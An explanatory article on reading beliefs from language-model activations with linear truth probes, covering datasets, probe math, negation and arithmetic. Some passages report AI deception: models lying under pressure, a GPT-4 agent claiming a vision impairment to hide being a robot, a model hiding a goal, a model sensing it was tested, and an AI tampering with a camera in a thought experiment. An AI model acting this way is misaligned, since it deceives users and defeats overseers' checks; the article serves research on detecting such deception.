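# Inferring what a language model believes from how it represents true and false statements

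## What does it mean to read a belief from a model's activations?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can record. Since about 2022, several research groups have found that these numbers tend to differ systematically between true and false statements. A simple classifier that receives only the numbers can often tell that "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false. Some researchers see this as a way to find out what a model believes, while others think it shows much less. The disagreement depends partly on what the numbers are and partly on what "belief" could mean for this kind of program.

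### From a sentence to a point in space

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens, including the full stop. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Two things happen at each layer, as the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network works on each token's vector separately. Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

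vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's update + the network's update

Engineers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It consists of 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Information flows only forward through the text, so the activation over "Paris" holds nothing about the word "France", which comes later. The earliest activation that could reflect whether the whole statement is true is therefore the one over its last word, just before the full stop. The model predicts the next token from only the final vector of the latest token, so any earlier information that bears on the continuation has to be gathered there.

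That shows where a summary of the statement could be stored. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) swaps activations between prompts to test whether one is there. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Back on the Chicago prompt, they swapped in the saved activations for one token at one layer at a time and measured how far each swap pushed the model from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark infer that the activations at the last word and full stop carry information about the whole statement, probably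 including its truth. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, they found this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

### Directions, probes and scores

Suppose someone records the activation at the full stop of a thousand true and a thousand false statements about cities. Each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives each statement a single score. If true statements score high and false ones low, the direction is a truth direction.

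People can't visualize 4,096 dimensions, so researchers often start with principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. The method doesn't use labels for which statements are true, so if true and false statements form separate groups in the plot, truth (or something correlated with it) must account for much of the variation. Marks and Tegmark got plots like this from the two larger LLaMA-2 models, helped by having written each set of statements to vary in little besides truth.

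A probe does get the labels. It is a small classifier, separate from the model, and in its simplest form it is linear, meaning that it only weights and adds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which happens to use the Paris sentence as an example, follows a typical recipe. Take the final token's activation at one layer, subtract the average activation so that the cloud is centred on zero, fit the weights by logistic regression on 70% of the statements, and test on the remaining 30%. The fitted probe computes

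probability of "true" = σ(w · (x − m))

where x is the activation, m the average, w the direction, and σ an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average true activation minus the average false one.

A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. It compares the technique to decoding brain scans, as do Herrmann and Levinstein. The probe never receives the text, so using it is like trying to tell from a scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

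Good accuracy on held-out city statements shows only that the probe can separate true from false statements about cities. Researchers are therefore interested in transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement classifies another. Plain accuracy can mislead here, because all the scores for a new subject may shift up or down together, leaving the order intact but putting the old cut-off between true and false in the wrong place. Many researchers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If two true statements score 3.1 and 0.4 and two false ones score 1.2 and −2.0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0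 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the probe, unlike a guess, has found a real separation but has its sign wrong.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a truth probe achieved an AUROC on new data of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, but warns that such probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

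### Four things that can come apart

A model's statement that Paris is in France involves four things: the fact about Paris, the sentence the model wrote, what a probe can decode from the model's activations, and what the model believes, if it believes anything. All four agree in this example, but they can differ in other cases, which lets us distinguish them.

Marks and Tegmark report that, after the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which would make the finished sentence false. "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that the "not" fails to outweigh the association, so it would be odd to conclude that the model is mistaken about Paris.

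When a model says something false that it believes, its belief differs from the truth. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call this inaccuracy and reserve the word "lying" for a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made to convince someone. As a behavioural working definition of belief, they ask about the same fact several times under no pressure and count a consistent answer as what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, point out that a statement the model believes to be false can also be true. For example, a model that wrongly believed Paris was in Belgium might write that Paris is in France in order to deceive.

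The same paper describes a case in which what a model says differs from what it believes. Two models, each trained to have a hidden goal, both deny having one particular goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text which denial is the lie. A probe on the activations, much more elaborate than a linear one, distinguished the two sets of transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995.

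A probe may also decode knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a linear classifier to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it among its 1,000 answers. The overall relative gap between decoded and expressed knowledge ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

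The gap between what can be decoded and what the model believes is the hardest to determine, because a probe learns whatever predicts its labels. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on likely and unlikely continuations of ordinary text, with no true or false statements, and it accurately classified statements about Spanish words in a dataset where the true statements are also the probable ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe can learn the task itself and reveal little about what the representation encodes. An activation can also contain information that doesn't affect what the model does next.

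### Why look inside at all

We usually infer people's beliefs from what they say and do. Economists can also test those beliefs by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money, and that its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, which psychologists cannot do with a human subject.

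What a model writes is unreliable evidence of what it believes. When Ren and colleagues gave models a reason to state a falsehood, the models contradicted their own unpressured answers in between 27% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). These were models of early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but current models could still do the same. Asking a model to report on its own internal states does not solve the problem either. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activations, and found the results "fairly messy", with other explanations for much of what looks like introspection.

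Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes this reasoning reveals that the answer is deceptive. In a case OpenAI documented in 2023, an agent built on GPT-4 wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a worker that it had a vision impairment. But written reasoning may not reveal what a model has already concluded. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, well before a second model could predict it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions the gap shrank, and in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, it nearly vanished. Linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than chance, while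 the probes that worked pooled activations across many tokens, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability researchers were moving towards methods that inspect activations, partly because more of a model's thinking may now happen without being put into words. Earlier that year, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a system to translate activations into English. They describe cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. They concede that the underlying belief can't be observed, and their evidence for it is indirect. Translations suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested appeared more often for test transcripts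 than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), before most of this work. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond by choosing actions that it predicts will lead the security camera to show a safe diamond. Some of those actions tamper with the camera, and to predict the picture correctly the AI must in some sense register the tampering. If people trained the AI to answer questions about situations simple enough for them to check, two different systems would pass the training. One would report what the AI has worked out, and the other would report what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers would differ only where the person is fooled. A truth probe trained on statements that people can label faces much the same ambiguity. Linear probes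 are older than the problem's name. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to Alain and Bengio, who used them on image classifiers. Burns and colleagues searched language models for a truth direction without labels in 2022, and Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements in 2023, though Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that such probes could fail on sentences containing "not".

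### The inference from separation to belief

The case for reading beliefs from activations runs like this:

1. True and false statements separate in the model's activations.
2. The separation is shared across subjects, so a direction found with cities also sorts word meanings or sums.
3. The model uses the separation, so that moving an activation along the direction changes what the model goes on to write.
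4. Therefore a statement's place along the direction shows whether the model takes it to be true.

It is easiest to show that a probe separates true from false statements within one subject, but this is also the weakest evidence of belief. A probe could sort statements about cities by detecting that "Paris" and "France" often appear together. That explanation is less likely if the probe also works on other subjects. But the probe could still be detecting whether a statement is widely believed or would appear in a textbook, because both properties apply to every subject and match truth on nearly any statement that people can label with confidence. Evidence that the model uses the direction found by the probe addresses a separate concern, that the information is present but unused. It doesn't show what the model uses the direction for.

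So the three premises do not establish the conclusion without an account of what would count as a belief in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model, and they treat each criterion as a matter of degree.

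## How do true and false statements separate inside a model?

By 2023 several groups had trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but some failed on statements containing "not". It was hard to tell whether the probes, the models or the test statements caused these failures, because many of the statements were ambiguous or about facts too obscure for the models to have learned. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote simple statements that the models had very probably learned were true or false, and compared how LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) represented them.

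### Statements that differ in little besides truth

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset, which later researchers often reuse, of 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public database and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They picked the false country at random, weighting each country by how often it appeared in the true statements. Without this weighting, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could have scored well just by detecting that word.

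Another set has 354 statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted by hand any words with more than one reasonable translation. Both sets have a negated version, made by inserting "not". Other sets contain comparisons of two numbers, or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or".

When Marks and Tegmark joined two statements with "and", they made each part true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that half of the joined statements are true and the truth of one part doesn't predict the truth of the other. If each part were true half the time, only a quarter of the joined statements would be true. For harder tests, they borrowed messier sets of statements from other researchers. One includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled "true".

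### Why researchers read the full stop

The swaps between the Chicago and Toronto prompts had suggested that the model stores whether a statement is true at the statement's last word and full stop. Activations at the end of the prompt also affected the answer, but they translate directly into words like "true" and "TRUE", so they hold the answer itself. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop at layer 15, roughly the last layer where a swap there still affected the answer. They then removed the worked examples and the question and gave the model each statement alone, so nothing prompted it to consider whether the statement was true.

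Reading the model's activations at the full stop rather than the last word matters because the last word can affect the results. Over the last word, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that all the statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or not. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured this problem in small models, using pairs like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If both sentences end with a full stop, their final tokens are identical, so nothing can separate them before the first layer and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC at that point averaged 0.534 across six models. This small difference distorted other measurements. A full probe normally beat a single direction by 0.094 on average, but by only 0.016 without the full stop, which wrongly made truth look almost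 one-dimensional.

### The plots, and how they change with size

In principal component plots for LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate quickly in the early-middle layers. The separation appears somewhat later for statements joined with "and", presumably because they take longer to process.

Each plot shows only that true and false statements of one kind separate. A more interesting test is to plot other kinds of statements on the same axes. In LLaMA-2-13B, the main axis of the city statements also separated true from false in other sets, including the messy ones. But the axes for different kinds of statements did not always align. At layer 12, for example, the city statements and their negations each separated cleanly, but along roughly perpendicular axes.

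Larger models separated true statements from false ones more consistently across datasets. The smallest model grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The middle model separated them by truth, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and the largest used one direction for both. Probes trained on one dataset also classified the others more accurately in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models represent surface features and that larger ones also represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. Three models from one family are limited evidence for such a general conclusion.

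Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, add evidence from newer models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) counted as a success, but the trend fits the earlier one.

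Bao and colleagues also checked that probes don't create the separation. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the original weights, so the separation comes from the model's training.

### From two averages to a probe

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, finds the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that these weights may not point in the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and city size along another, and the two aren't at right angles. Differences in city size then add noise to measurements along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts the weights to cancel this noise, which gives a probe that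 classifies well but no longer points along the truth direction.

Their alternative is the cruder probe that needs no fitting, the average true activation (μ⁺) minus the average false one (μ⁻):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Anything that varies independently of truth tends to average out. A new statement is classified as true if its centred activation has a positive score along θ.

Suppose a model's representations had two dimensions instead of thousands, with true statements at (3, 3) and (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, −3) and (−3, 1). The true average is (2, 1) and the false average is (−2, −1), so the difference between them is θ = (4, 2). The true point (1, −1) scores 4 − 2 = 2, which is only just on the correct side of zero.

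The second coordinate is to blame, because it varies a lot within each group. Subtracting each group's average leaves the deviations (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The average square is 1 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second, and the products of the two coordinates cancel out. The covariance matrix Σ, which records these quantities, is therefore diag(1, 4), meaning 1 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correction multiplies θ by the inverse of Σ. In this example, that simply divides each weight by the variance of its coordinate:

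Σ⁻¹θ = (4/1, 2/4) = (4, 0.5)

The noisy coordinate now counts for much less.

| Point | Label | Score with θ = (4, 2) | Score with Σ⁻¹θ = (4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | true | 18 | 13.5 |
| (1, −1) | true | 2 | 3.5 |
| (−1, −3) | false | −10 | −5.5 |
| (−3, 1) | false | −10 | −11.5 |

Both directions classify all four points correctly. Dividing a score by the length of the direction gives the point's distance from the boundary, and for the closest point, (1, −1), the correction increases that distance from 0.45 to 0.87.

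This gain depends on keeping the cut-off at zero, midway between the two averages. If each direction could have its own best cut-off, the uncorrected direction would leave more room around these four points (1.34 against 1.12). But the correction does better separate the wider clouds that the points represent. It increases the gap between the average true and false scores from 3.5 to 4.1 within-group standard deviations, and no other direction gives a larger gap.

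The general argument assumes that the true activations form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around μ⁺, and the false ones a cloud of the same shape around μ⁻. The logarithm of such a cloud's density at a point x is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), plus a constant. Subtract the false version from the true one. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both and cancels, leaving a formula that only weights and adds:

log odds that x is true = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

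The weights are the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ. Logistic regression assumes the same linear form but fits the weights directly, as *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the same direction when given unlimited data from such clouds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that, under the same assumptions, no other score can have a higher AUROC than the one this direction gives.

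With real activations, Σ is harder to invert. If there are fewer statements than dimensions, it has no inverse, so researchers first use shrinkage, which blends Σ with the covariance of a cloud that spreads equally in every direction. The correction can still help considerably. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the two directions on a related task, detecting when a model has made something up. The plain difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.834, and the corrected direction 0.920. Once the difference between the averages was removed, a linear probe scored 0.499, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that predicts this result: if two groups have the same average, no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

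Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the new statements are of the same kind as the training statements. Σ describes the variation unrelated to truth in one dataset, and that variation changes with the subject. For other kinds of statements, they use θ without the correction, which was about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger models.

### What "not" does to the direction

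A probe trained only on affirmative statements can rank false negated statements above true ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, Vicidomini found a direction that sorted statements with an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal.

For statements about cities, such a probe probably detects whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark call this kind of feature "close association". "Paris" and "France" match in "Paris is in France", which is true, and they match equally well in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects the match gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

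Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a simple model with two directions. They took six topics, including cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols and inventors, each with affirmative and negated statements, and recorded the activation over the last token at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They approximate each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues find both by least squares, choosing the two vectors that bring the approximations as close as possible to the real activations.

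The sign of t_P depends on τ·p, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". So for the city statements, t_P corresponds to whether the city is in the named country. Despite its name, it doesn't mark whether a statement contains "not".

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how the reversal happens. If μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), training on the affirmative statements alone gives the direction t_G + t_P = (1, 2).

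| Statement | Truth | Position | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction misclassifies both negated statements. If we train on all four statements, the average true position is (1, 0) and the average false position is (−1, 0), so the second coordinate cancels and θ points along t_G. This explains why Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training set improved transfer to other negated statements, even though those statements contained no new facts.

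Whether a probe reverses depends on which direction is longer. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P, and the product of those two directions is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer, the product is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true. If they are equally long, the product is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones at all. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements.

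Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics left out of training. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from their two-direction model. They found a similar pair of directions in versions of Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2.

The two directions don't account for all of the separation, though. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, true and false statements about cities still separated, along a direction that didn't work for other topics. So part of what a city probe detects is specific to cities, and training on a balanced mix of topics helps keep that part out of t_G.

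### How the balance shifts from layer to layer

Marks and Tegmark had already noticed that the relation between the city statements and their negations changes across the layers of a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. These are the three cases in the formula above, in order.

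In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi measured the shift in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how much each direction explains of the truth-related variance, the variation left after averaging away differences unrelated to truth. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

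If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes at layer 7 is about −0.58, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Consistent with this, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on new affirmative ones from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. It began to transfer to negated statements in the middle layers.

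Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 because true and false statements differ most there relative to the variation within each group. The two directions, t_G and t_P, also happen to be equally long at that layer. This explains why true and false negated statements overlap along the affirmative direction in Bürger and colleagues' plots, instead of separating well or reversing.

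The results from Bao and colleagues need rechecking for the same reason. They also read Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, so their probes' failures on two topics may reflect the choice of layer more than the model itself. The same probes might have worked a few layers later.

Negation probably appears late because the model processes it in several steps. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in the early layers first moves information about "not" to the word it negates. The model then builds a representation of the negated phrase and moves it to the end of the sentence. Until then, the activation at the full stop can reflect that "Paris" and "France" are associated without reflecting the "not".

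Training can matter as well as depth. All four models that Poulis and colleagues studied had received further training to follow instructions. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The prompts asked whether a statement was true, and the probes read the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. In two models before fine-tuning, probes trained on affirmative city statements tended to rank false negated city statements above true ones, with AUROCs of roughly 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from Laubrock's own measure). After fine-tuning, the AUROCs were about 0.69 and 0.98. Fine-tuning seems to help some smaller models, but it can't always be necessary, since the plain version of Llama-3.1-70B passed on five of Bao's six topics.

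### What a two-dimensional plot can hide or exaggerate

Principal component analysis picks the directions along which activations vary most, and the truth direction may not be among them. Poulis and colleagues report that the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in activations for city statements at layer 25, but only about 1% for simple sums, even though true and false sums still separate along it. A principal component plot of those sums could easily fail to show the separation.

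The main direction of difference between true and false statements can also be polarity-sensitive rather than general. Vicidomini looked for this direction in pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, without telling the method which statements contained "not". The direction found had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.16 with the general one. Extra dimensions can also obscure a real difference. For a broader set of facts, many of which the model probably didn't know, true and false statements formed no distinct clusters in a three-dimensional plot, but a single direction still separated them with an AUROC of about 0.79.

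Averaging activations can make the separation look more dramatic than it is. Bürger and colleagues reduced each set of statements to one average true point and one average false point, and found that two components accounted for over 60% of the variance among these points. In the raw activations, the same two components account for about 10%. Averaging is a reasonable way to isolate truth, but a reader who sees only the 60% might think truth dominates the model's representation of a sentence.

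Plots that use a probe's direction as an axis can also mislead. With 4,096 dimensions and about 1,100 training statements, some direction will almost always separate the training points perfectly, even if the labels are random. A clean split among the training points is therefore not evidence that the direction tracks truth, and the direction has to be tested on new statements.

Researchers usually subtract each dataset's own average before plotting, which centres every cloud of points on the same spot. This makes directions easy to compare but hides how far apart the clouds originally were. The average isn't available when a probe has to classify a single statement on an unfamiliar subject. When Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on the other topics and tested it on cities, it misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false statements that it labelled true, such as "The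 city of Bijie is in Indonesia". The true and false city statements separated perfectly along the direction t_G, with an AUROC of 1.0, so the errors came from a misplaced cut-off.

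## Are false sums represented like other false statements?

Knowing which words often occur together, like "Paris" and "France", can help a model tell true claims about cities from false ones. It helps much less with arithmetic, because few texts contain "37 + 15 = 52" and the model mostly has to work out the answer. If the model's representations of true and false sums differ in the same direction as its representations of true and false claims about cities, that direction probably reflects more than which words occur together.

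### Comparing two numbers

Marks and Tegmark built two sets of 1,980 comparisons, one with statements like "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and one with "smaller" in place of "larger". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. They left out small numbers because LLaMA-13B's representations of one and ten are much further apart than those of fifty and sixty, and these differences would have dominated the plots.

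These two sets separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. As with negated city statements, the reversal may come from a feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. For comparisons, that feature could be whether the first number is bigger.

| Statement | Truth | Is the first number bigger? |
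|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | true | yes |
| Fifty-four is larger than eighty-one | false | no |
| Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four | false | yes |
| Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one | true | no |

If the 13B model represents this feature strongly and truth only weakly, true and false statements will separate in opposite directions in the two sets. The feature cancels out in a probe trained on both sets, just as the polarity-sensitive direction does when the training set includes negated statements.

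Other models do seem to have such a feature. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could identify the larger of two numbers from a model's activations, even when the numbers were very close. When asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, the same models were right only 50–70% of the time. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces the comparison inside Qwen, which represents numbers along a curve but compares them using a single straight direction. One attention head brings the two numbers together. Neither result is about LLaMA-2, so the explanation for the reversal remains a guess.

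In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both sets of comparisons classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. The comparisons and the Spanish statements share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the models represent something common to both, though it might not be truth. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95 for LLaMA-2-70B), so a probe that detected probable text would also do well.

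### Equations with one, two or three operations

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues generated 1,000 equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", 1,000 with two, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and 1,000 with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The equations use all four basic operations on whole numbers below 100. Half of them are false, with answers that are too high or too low by 1 to 10, so that they aren't obviously wrong. The researchers tested four small models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

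True and false equations separate much later in the network than simple statements about cities, which probes could classify from layer 4. For single-operation equations, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and kept improving through the late layers.

At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues applied the probe trained on single-operation equations to three sets of statements about cities: plain statements, negated ones, and pairs joined with "and". The average AUROC was 0.96, so in this model the direction from false to true is much the same for simple sums as for city facts. But the AUROC only compares city statements with each other, so false sums and false city statements could still be represented far apart.

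### What happens between "37 + 15 =" and the full stop

"37 + 15 = 52." and "37 + 15 = 54." are identical up to the equals sign, so the model's activations are too. At the equals sign, the model has to predict what comes next, so it prepares an answer there.

Models don't seem to work out a sum by adding digits and carrying, as people do on paper. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron in a late layer responds to results between 4 and 6 and promotes the tokens "5", "05" and "005". For 37 + 15, one neuron might promote numbers in the fifties and another might promote numbers ending in 2, which together would favour 52.

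The model then reads "52" or "54", followed by the full stop. To distinguish the equations there, it has to compare the written answer with the one it worked out at the equals sign. Attention can only copy information that earlier layers have produced, so if the answer forms at the equals sign around layer 20, it can't affect the full stop before layer 21 unless the model works it out again. The link between Paris and France needs no calculation, which probably explains why the city statements separate so much earlier.

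The model may not need to compute the whole answer to detect a false equation. Seven plus five ends in 2, so the last digits alone show that 54 is wrong. Of the 20 possible errors in the false equations (1 to 10 in either direction), only +10 and −10 leave the last digit unchanged. For addition and multiplication, a model that checked only last digits would therefore catch about 90% of the false answers, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.95. Good separation of single-operation equations therefore doesn't prove that the model has computed the full result. The transfer to city facts still shows that the outcome of whatever check the model uses affects activations in the same direction as the truth of a city statement.

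### Asking the model for an assessment

In those tests, the model read each statement without instructions. Poulis and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for an assessment, such as "Is the following correct?" followed by the statement and "Answer:". With these prompts, the single-operation probe classified the city statements perfectly, with an average AUROC of 1.0. The probe trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred only weakly without instructions, reached 0.96.

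These higher scores are weaker evidence of a shared representation of truth than the original 0.96. After "Answer:", the model is about to give the same verdict on a false sum as on a false claim about a city, so a probe might only be detecting the model's next word. The control experiments fit this explanation. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the truth directions closely matched those found without instructions. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright.", transfer was about the same as without instructions. The effect therefore seems to depend on both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it.

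A model's verdict can also be wrong. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged 1,000 simple sums. An axis derived from their final-layer activations predicted the models' own verdicts very well (AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00). It predicted the correct verdicts less consistently, with AUROCs from 0.71 for Gemma-2 9B to 0.999 for Qwen2.5 72B. In the weaker models, such an axis mostly shows what the model is about to answer.

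Researchers can separate the verdict from the word that expresses it by changing what the word means. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports tests in which "No" meant that an answer was correct. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts then scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, while Qwen2.5-14B's scored 0.80. Those tests didn't use sums, but the same reversal would show whether the perfect transfer from sums to cities depends on the shared answer word.

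The effect of instructions also varies between models. Instructions improved transfer from equations to city facts in the Llama models, but in the Gemma models they more clearly improved transfer from counting tasks to city facts.

### More steps, and counting

Adding operations quickly weakens the separation between true and false equations. In the layer 25 plots for Llama-3.1-8B, the two are largely mixed together when equations have two or three operations, even along the direction that best separates them. With the "Is the following correct?" prompt, a probe trained and tested on three-operation equations had an AUROC of only 0.59. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

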